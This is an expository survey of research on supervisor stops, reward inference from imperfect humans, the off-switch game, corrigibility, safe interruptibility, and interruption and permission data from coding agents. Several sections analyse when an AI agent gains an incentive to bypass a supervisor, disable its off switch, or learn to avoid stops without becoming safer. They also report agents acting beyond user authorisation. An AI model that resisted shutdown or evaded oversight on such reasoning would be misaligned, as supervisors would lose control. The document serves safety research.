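Mistakes reduce the information further. In the signal detection example, the attentive supervisor's decisions provide about 0.033 bits per episode on whether there was a fault, whereas those of a supervisor who made no mistakes would provide 0.081.

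### Stops and comparisons between runs

A learner could get different information by asking the supervisor which of two complete runs was better. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind leave fewer possible reward functions than unlimited stops do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. They also assume that the supervisor never errs and that any two runs can be compared.

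The result that unlimited comparisons provide more information than stops follows partly from the researchers' assumptions. Their model treats a stop as a comparison between the full run and the halted one, so unlimited comparisons include all the information that stops can provide. To prove that comparisons provide more, the researchers also assume that at least one comparison can't be inferred from the stops.

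A stop implies that the supervisor rated continuing the run below halting it, and that inequality can involve only features that occur in the run. Suppose a robot arm scores 1 for delivering a mug, −5 for carrying it over a laptop and −2 for carrying it over a carpet. One route crosses the laptop and the other crosses the carpet, for totals of −4 and −1. A halted arm scores 0, so the supervisor stops it on both routes. The supervisor would also stop it on both if the penalties for the laptop and the carpet were swapped, so the stops don't show which route is worse. A single comparison between the routes would, and the arm would need to know this if it had to deliver the mug.

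In one small grid world, Larian and colleagues tracked the range of possible rewards as they added random pieces of feedback, up to a total of 20. The range kept shrinking with comparisons but soon levelled off with stops.

Stops can still be more useful than comparisons in practice. In a test with patches of lava, learners trained on randomly collected stops did better in new layouts than learners trained on randomly collected comparisons. Lava mattered most for the reward, and the stops clustered just before it, while the two runs in a random comparison seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

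Comparisons can't make up for a lack of variety in the environment either. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment allows differences between runs that the first doesn't, some wrong reward function will fit all possible feedback from the first. If nobody ever leaves a laptop near the shelf, the learner can't find out how much a laptop matters, however much supervision it gets there.

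### What people want and how they err

A single stop can't show whether the supervisor was cautious or overestimated the risk, and an unlimited log doesn't help if the overestimate is consistent. One supervisor of a robot arm might consider a collision 9 times as bad as a needless halt but always overestimate small risks tenfold. Another might judge risks correctly and consider a collision 99 times as bad. Both would stop the arm at the same moments, even though the first would be better off with an arm that took more risks.

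Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

π = *p*(*R*)

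They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so better records wouldn't help. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Applied to the supervisor of the mug arm, the argument allows explanations like these:

| What the supervisor wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
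| mugs to stay intact | sensibly, with some mistakes |
| mugs to break | by consistently acting against their own wishes |
| nothing in particular | by a fixed habit |
| to press the button exactly when they do press it | perfectly |

Simplicity gives almost no reason to believe that the supervisor wants mugs intact rather than broken. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which adds only a few symbols to the program. The last two rows are about as simple as an explanation can be, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour and these require little else.

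The researchers also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last two, partly because a full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture. Program length depends on the programming language, so their results hold only for languages they consider reasonable.

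A learner that only has to predict stops, such as the Blocker, which learned to copy a person's decisions to intervene, doesn't need to know which of the four explanations is right, because they all predict the same stops. The difference matters when a learner uses the inferred reward to choose its own actions. Without any assumptions about the planner, any policy it chooses could fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall, under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

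Yet people routinely judge what others want and when those others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone.

### Known tasks, other feedback and limited assumptions

If an engineer gives a supervisor a task with a known reward *R*, such as a point for each delivered mug and a fine for each broken one, the supervisor's behaviour reveals something about their errors, and so about *p*. Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to estimate the reliability parameter β. In their small study, seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards in a grid world. The researchers estimated β from four of the rewards and then tried to infer the fifth. For demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls, the estimated β worked better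 than the usual β = 1. For comparisons, where people made few mistakes, it did no worse. The study didn't include stops.

This approach requires people to adopt the assigned reward and to make the same kinds of errors in the real task as in the assigned one. In simulations, the best-fitting β was similar across rewards for short-sighted people. It varied more for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and estimating β brought no improvement for them. A supervisor who risks only a fine in points may also be much calmer than one protecting somebody's hand.

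Learners can also combine stops with other kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from different sets of options. A nervous supervisor might stop the arm, then later watch a simulation of the rest of the run and rate it as fine. If the learner assumes that people make fewer errors when they have time to think, it can treat the stop as a mistake. It needs that assumption because ratings are behaviour too, and a supervisor who wanted mugs broken but always acted against their own wishes would also rate safe runs highly.

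The assumptions can be modest. If the learner assumes only that the supervisor prefers an intact mug to a broken one, it can reject the explanation that reverses the reward. To distinguish caution from overestimated risk, it needs to assume more, for example that the supervisor's risk estimates are right on average. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will let the learner infer the rest from data. They see promise in one early attempt where the learner at first expects only random errors and then adapts to the person's systematic ones.

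### What a wrong assumption costs

A wrong teacher model can make a weak algorithm look good, as the ranking test in *Q-OIL* showed, and it can also lead a learner to the wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues derive a limit for the case in which a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount *g*:

probability of that choice under the true reward ≤ exp(−β × *g*)

Here, β is the value the learner assumes. The limit explains why overestimating β is so harmful after the person makes a single mistake. A low value is less risky because, if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones for any β.

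When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, the usual model of noisy choice reproduced the demonstrations closely, and about equally well with every reward function the researchers tried. A learner using that model ended up with a worse policy than a learner that accounted for the short-sightedness. Accurate predictions of a supervisor's stops therefore don't show that the learner has found the right reward.

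The learner may also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in grid worlds with lava. The median loss was zero for every type of error they studied, because the learner usually ended up with an equally good policy. The worst losses came when the learner wrongly believed the person had the best option and didn't know about other options the person did have. In the extreme case, the learner believed the person had made the worst possible choice and inferred nearly the opposite of what the person wanted.

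Even a small mistake about which options a person considered can greatly reduce the reward a learner earns. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and had to demonstrate one that crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Its policy earned 0.666 less reward than it would have if the learner had known which routes the person considered.

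The same mistake is easy to make with stops, though the researchers didn't test them. In the earlier example of the arm and the lamp, a supervisor who can stop the arm at any time will probably wait until just before it reaches the lamp. With β = 1, a learner that accounts for this gives the supervisor's silence at the start a probability of 97% under the true rewards. A learner that assumes the supervisor must choose between stopping the arm at once and letting it finish gives the same silence only 12%, and may conclude that the supervisor doesn't care about the lamp.

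## How supervisor and learner change each other

A learner can affect whether the supervisor is able to stop it, and it has a reason to prevent a stop if it expects more reward from continuing. The supervisor also changes, because someone who has watched a robot arm deliver 500 mugs will judge the next delivery differently from the first. A log of interventions therefore reflects how the learner and supervisor adapt to each other.

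### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the learner's side with a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for the person. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, so both receive the same payoff.

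Suppose the mug arm could clear a whole shelf in one sweep. With probability 0.2 the shelf holds something fragile, and the sweep is worth −20 to the owner. Otherwise the sweep is worth 10. The owner knows whether the shelf holds something fragile, but the arm does not. Switching off is worth 0.

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

wait for an owner who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more because the owner vetoes only the harmful sweeps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

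This result holds only if the stop depends on how good the action is. If a faulty power supply halted the arm half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 2, so the arm would do better to bypass the supply. A robot that treated its supervisor's stops as random would have the same reason to bypass the supervisor.

Real supervisors fall somewhere in between. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the sweep is good or bad, then:

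value of waiting = 0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε

Waiting is worth more than 4 only while ε is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who err less often when more is at stake. If the owner wrongly vetoed 27% of the good sweeps but allowed only 12% of the harmful ones, waiting would be worth about 5.4. At the other extreme, they describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer them an off switch.

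The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Let *p* be the probability that the sweep is harmful. For *p* up to one third, waiting is better than acting at once as long as

ε < 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

At *p* = 0.2 the limit is one third, but at *p* = 0.02 it is about 4%. An arm that had learned from earlier stops to lower its estimate to 2% would therefore overrule an owner who errs 5% of the time. The owner gains from this if the estimate is right, but if it is wrong, the arm no longer has a reason to accept the correction it needs.

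Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a designer who keeps the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

### When the person knows less than the system

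The owner in the example knows exactly what the sweep would do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant doesn't, but it knows which version its code for the job was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff for running the code depends on both versions.

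| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user sometimes, even though both want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

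If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that in some games, partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or allowing limited messages between the two, make the assistant defer less often.

Stop buttons often involve the same imbalance, because a supervisor seldom sees everything that the system's sensors record. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that a system learning a person's goals will shut down when a vigilant person would want it to. One condition is that the system knows what the person has observed, and another is that the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would have been better. The attentive supervisor in the signal detection example regularly breaks that last condition, since about 85% of their stops are false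 alarms. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system with this supervisor might still shut down when it should, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Should a robot obey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who orders an action at each step and a robot that can follow the order or do something else. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's orders, but one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants can do better when the person makes mistakes, provided that its model of the person is correct. Eventually, the robot that infers follows only the orders that are best for the person. Its long-run advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

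A learner can misread a stop if its model of the supervisor leaves out something the supervisor cares about. Suppose a robot arm's model of its owner covers speed and breakages but not noise. If the owner stops the arm at night because someone is asleep, the arm can only treat the stop as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than ones that always obeyed.

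In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model is complete, some set of preferences will nearly always make any single order the best choice. If the model often fails to explain an order, it probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

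Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the reasoning that leads a robot to accept shutdown may itself be faulty. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and has no incentive to obey a shutdown command. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however good the person's orders are.

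If shutdown is hard-coded, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. The mug arm's category 0 stop is hard-coded in this sense, because it cuts the power whatever the arm has calculated. However, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which the button works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a robot that works properly switch itself off. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received stops working once avoiding the button brings even a small advantage.

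Carey also describes a fault that the test proposed by Milli and colleagues would miss. If the software confuses two actions, the robot may predict every order correctly by its own measure and still always carry out the worse action. One of the two could be shutting down. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

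The two papers are closer on practical advice than on theory. Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, because models of human preferences are almost certain to be wrong. The papers disagree about whether a robot can be expected to detect errors in its own model. Carey's case is stronger for the emergency stop, which exists for use when other safeguards have failed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports him in part. It proves that, for a class of problems in which a system can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward, no single reward function can meet all five criteria for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. It proposes using several objectives in a fixed order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

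### Learning as if no further stop will come

The off-switch game relies on the robot's uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts this with indifference, where designers try to make a system neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

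"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. But the person stopped it because of the rain, and the designers still want it to fetch boxes.

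Whether interruptions have this effect depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value *Q* of each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × highest *Q* available in the next state

Sarsa: reward + γ × *Q* of the action the robot takes next

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an action the software forces on the robot. Sarsa uses the forced action in its target, so the reward lost to interruptions lowers the value it learns for going outside. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the robot was forced to do.

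The researchers' proof uses a problem with two states, which can stand for inside and outside. A step inside earns 0.9. Going outside earns 1, as does each further step there. An interruption sends the robot back in for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.5 and an interruption at half of the steps outside, the two rules arrive at these values for a robot that is inside:

| Learning rule | Value of going out | Value of staying in |
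|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Sarsa | 1.63 | 1.80 |

Q-learning still favours going out, but Sarsa now favours staying in. Without interruptions, both rules would learn the values in the first row. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if an interruption always succeeds in the same place. The researchers therefore let the software ignore some button presses, and ignore fewer of them over time. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the software would still ignore 11% of presses after 10,000 steps and 7% after a million. A constant in the formula can make ignored presses rarer, but even a few would be unacceptable on a machine that could injure someone. The proof also assumes that the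 reward function is correct, and it covers only what the robot learns in the long run. The researchers leave open whether every learning algorithm, including those that adjust the policy directly, can be made safely interruptible.

### Stops as penalties

RLIF, which gives a reward of −1 just before each intervention, trains the learner to avoid whatever led to the stop, whereas a safely interruptible learner should go on behaving as before. Pronovost and colleagues describe training a system to avoid interventions as a common approach. The right aim depends on why the supervisor pressed the button. A robot should change its behaviour if the supervisor stopped it for nearly hitting a lamp, but not if the supervisor stopped it because it was caught in the rain.

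Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions only if they change a robot's actions but not its reward. If an engineer subtracts 1 from the reward for each stop, the robot will learn to avoid stops in any way it can. It may behave better, but it may also make it harder for the supervisor to intervene. An engineer who trains on stops should therefore keep the stop button and the supervisor's view of the robot out of the robot's control, and exclude stops unrelated to its behaviour.

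*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an early test of a similar concern. A simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. One square on the way had a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the run, which represented a human interruption. Pressing a button elsewhere on the grid removed that square. An agent rewarded only for speed learns to press the button. Frye and Feige instead used 50 queries to train their agent to imitate the choices a "parent" preferred. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the trained agent never chose to press the button.

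The parent was a program that gave perfect feedback, and Frye and Feige assumed that it would never favour an attempt to avoid an interruption. The test therefore shows that the agent could learn this preference from a few answers, but not that a person would recognize a less obvious attempt.

### Supervisors adapt too

People judge an action partly by what they have come to expect from the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an experiment where online participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing a forbidden area. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs, participants saw either a bad dog that crossed the area, an alright dog that avoided it by a detour, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third run, every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step on a scale from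 −50 to 50.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| bad | +9.8 |
| alright | −18.3 |
| good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Both values on the right assume that the learner follows its current policy afterwards. Suppose a rough approach to the shelf is worth 2, a passable one 5 and a smooth one 8. While the mug arm's approaches are nearly always rough, a passable approach has an advantage of about +3. Once they are nearly always smooth, its advantage is about −3. The advantage of a smooth approach falls from about 6 to about 0, so a trainer would gradually stop praising it. Trainers do give less feedback over time, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainers may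 just be tired.

The formula doesn't fit all the ratings. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, but participants rated this case at −18.3 on average. They may have compared the dog's behavior with the improvement they hoped for.

The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy accordingly. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy stays as it is, so the learner can keep a good habit after the praise has stopped. TAMER is designed on the assumption that an action gets the same feedback at every stage of training, so it can unlearn a good habit when the praise stops.

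Similarly, a supervisor who wants to teach might let a robot arm make a clumsy approach while its movements are still erratic, then stop it for the same approach a month later, when it usually moves smoothly. A log that combines both periods will show a stop in one case and no stop in the other for the same state and action. A teacher model that depends only on state and action can only average them. An engineer could record which version of the policy was running and include it as an input to the teacher model, or give older entries less weight.

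A supervisor who only wants to prevent harm has less reason to change standards, because a broken mug is just as bad however well the arm usually behaves. But their expectations of the arm will still change. This can lead them to intervene more or less often, since people relaxed in the table-clearing experiments, while some trainers of the rat-chasing dog became stricter.

### What a falling intervention rate means

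Engineers may take a falling intervention rate as a sign that the system is improving. To see the difficulty, assume that the supervisor never raises a false alarm. Then:

stop rate = share of episodes with a fault × share of episodes watched × hit rate while watching

If 4% of episodes have a fault, and the supervisor watches 90% of episodes with a hit rate of 90%, the stop rate is 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 3.24%. This rate can halve to 1.62% in several ways. The last two columns of the table are per 10,000 episodes.

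| What changed | Episodes with a fault | Episodes watched | Hit rate | Stops | Faults without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 4% | 90% | 90% | 324 | 76 |
| the learner makes fewer faults | 2% | 90% | 90% | 162 | 38 |
| the supervisor watches less | 4% | 45% | 90% | 162 | 238 |
| some of both | 3% | 60% | 90% | 162 | 138 |
| the remaining faults are harder to notice | 4% | 90% | 45% | 162 | 238 |

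The stop rate is the same in the last four rows, but more than six times as many faults get past the supervisor in the worst rows as in the best. The fourth row is a likely outcome when both sides adapt. The arm has improved and the supervisor has relaxed too much in response, so nearly twice as many faults go unstopped as at the start.

In the last row, the learner has come to avoid what triggers stops without becoming safer. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. Training on stops discourages only the faults that the supervisor notices, so other faults can take their place. A learner can also avoid stops by neglecting its task, as the simulated lander did when it hovered. With real supervisors, stops may also become rarer because someone who has got used to the arm raises fewer false alarms.

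Planting known faults helps with only some of these cases. If the supervisor has become less attentive, they will miss more of the planted faults. But if the learner's own faults have become harder to notice, a supervisor tested on the old, obvious kind will do as well as before, and the engineer may conclude that the system has improved.

The engineer could instead have someone inspect a random sample of the episodes that nobody stopped. In 1,000 of them, a careful reviewer should find about 4 faults if the learner has improved, and about 24 if the supervisor has stopped watching or the faults have become harder to notice. The reviewer needs more time or better information than the supervisor had, because a second person with the same view of the arm may miss the same faults.

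## Interruption records from web and coding agents

Most of the robot studies so far had no more than a few dozen supervisors. Companies that run coding agents have far larger records, because their software can log every press of the Escape key. These records cover enough people to show how supervision changes with experience and why people interrupt, although outsiders can't check most of the records.

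### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code turn by turn. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

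Users who approve each command before it runs have little reason to press Escape, but once they turn off the prompts, they can object only by interrupting. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users move from approving single actions to watching and stepping in. It also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings at the time required new users to approve each action.

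The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before reaching that many sessions.

Experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often per turn as new users, an increase that The Decoder, a technology news site, described as small. But some turns contain much more work than others. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a novice at the task typically led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. If the turns of new and experienced users differed as much, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Experience with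 Claude Code isn't the same as expertise in a task, so these figures aren't estimates, but they illustrate how the interruption rate can rise per turn while falling per action. A step-by-step teacher model needs the rate per action.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns in the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat, a public collection. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished on about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times for every interruption. A learner that took every uninterrupted turn as approved would be wrong about nearly half of them. A language model identified these objections. The developers in the collection had chosen to publish their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

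The two studies differ on how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues call this difference surprising, and different users, tasks or definitions could explain it. A well-timed question can prevent an interruption, so the interruption rate also depends on how often the agent asks.

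SWE-chat also suggests that interruptions reveal little about security flaws. An automatic scanner found 0.12 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where people wrote all the code they kept, and 0.47 where the agent wrote more than 99% of it. But the rates of interruption and later objection were similar in both groups. The comparison is rough because vulnerabilities are counted per line and the other rates per turn, but the result is consistent with users rarely noticing such flaws.

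### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions with their surrounding sessions and group the interruptions by reason. The table's final column shows what a learner could discourage if it penalized the agent's last action after every interruption.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | What a penalty could discourage |
|---|---|---|
| to provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% | a mistake, or a sensible guess made without the context |
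| the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | any long operation, such as a full set of tests |
| the user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | the action that had just helped |
| the user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | continuing with a task the user had set |
| the user changed the requirements | 5% | following the original request |

The remaining 32% had reasons that Anthropic's table doesn't list. The reasons in the last three rows, which add up to 19%, don't imply criticism of the agent. At an interruption rate of 9%, 1,000 turns produce 90 interruptions, of which about 17 would fall into these three rows. A method like RLIF would penalize the agent for all 90.

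People sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Some stop it after useful work because they have all the help they need, and others get impatient during long operations. A learner that treats these interruptions as signs of a mistake would repeatedly penalize the same kinds of good action. It might learn to skip slow tests, for example, even though the tests prevent mistakes. More data would reduce the effect of random noise, but it would not correct this bias, because these interruptions are more likely after some actions than others.

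The largest category is the hardest to interpret because it combines cases where the user forgot to give information with cases where the agent made an error. Claude's classifications of interruptions to its own work may also be too lenient. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the underlying sessions. The figures cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

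A learner can often better infer why the user interrupted from their next message. In the README session, the user repeated the original request, which suggests that the agent had done the wrong thing. A new requirement would suggest that it hadn't. But if the user interrupts and then leaves, the learner can't tell whether they got what they needed or gave up. Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything meaningful were one of the two most common kinds of failure.

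### What approvals and refusals show

Permission prompts avoid some of this ambiguity because each answer concerns one named action, but people approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. By the entropy formula, an answer to a permission prompt conveys at most 0.19 bits on average at the 97% approval rate, and an answer to a plan conveys at most 0.96 bits, about five times as much.

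Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

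Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the vigilance research on long watches. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and users approve 97% of all commands. If they refuse dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers did, they approve 86 of the 100. Dangerous commands then make up about 0.9% of approved commands, compared with 1% of all commands, and only 14 of the 300 refusals are of dangerous commands. A learner would therefore be wrong to treat approvals as proof of safety or refusals as proof of danger.

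Real developers may be more careful than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support a product decision. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions instead of the user, unless the user had chosen another default.

The change makes old and new logs hard to compare. In auto mode, the absence of a refusal usually means that nobody asked the user. Unprompted actions were already common before the change, when a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. An engineer should therefore record the permission mode with each action, and treat an approval, an automatic decision and an action that needed no permission as three different events.

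Refusals can still provide useful test cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The employee had refused each action, or someone had flagged it later. An early version of the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some work but had not agreed to overwrite the work's history. Such a test set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

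### Predicting when people step in

A web agent could use past interventions to predict when a user is about to step in, and ask for help at that moment. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected data for this purpose in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent that highlighted every step before taking it. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent or take over at any time.

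The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 recordings with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human-step total is uncertain because the published averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per chosen task imply only about 500.

Participants described three reasons for stepping in. They corrected errors, such as the agent repeating a useless action. They also expressed preferences, sometimes for the first time. For example, someone who had asked the agent to buy toothpaste might mention a brand only after seeing what it picked. Finally, they helped with page elements the agent couldn't operate, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs.

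The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they returned control to the agent.

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short, selective interventions, relatively early in the task, and then handed back control.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, but usually finished the task themselves.

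The four groups come from only 20 people, so their boundaries could easily change in a larger sample. Even so, the groups show why one teacher model may not suit everyone. Silence is some evidence that the agent is doing well when it comes from a hands-on user, but hardly any when it comes from a hands-off one.

Guo and colleagues trained two language models that can also process images, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict at each step whether the user will intervene. The models receive the history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. They were trained on 1,247 steps and tested on 251, of which 37 were interventions. Guo and colleagues report an improvement of 61.4–63.4% over the same models without this training. The table shows the source of this improvement.

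| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0% | none given |
| always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Gemma before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemma after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA before training | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA after training | 81.7% | 21.6% | 47.1% |

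Training raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA. A program that never predicted an intervention would do as well as the trained Gemma on this measure. The untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step, and it improved mainly because it stopped doing so. Part of LLaVA's improvement may come from learning the answer format, since its scores imply that the untrained model gave neither of the two permitted answers for 29 of the 37 interventions.

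The trained Gemma learned something about timing, since half of its warnings were correct even though only 15% of steps were interventions. But it gave only 16 warnings and missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

Guo and colleagues also use a timing score, which gives credit for a warning at exactly the right step and subtracts for earlier false alarms:

timing score = σ(*hit* − 0.2 × Σ *d*²) / σ(1)

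Here *hit* is 1 if the model warns at the right step and 0 otherwise, *d* is how many steps too early each false alarm comes, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct warning with one false alarm two steps earlier scores 0.75. The trained Gemma averaged 0.303, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without any training on the task. With 37 interventions, a difference this small is weak evidence that the trained Gemma is better.

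The test also left out the hands-off group, who would have the least use for warnings. The researchers split the data by task recording, not by person, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The scores therefore don't show how well the models would predict interventions by people who weren't in the training data.

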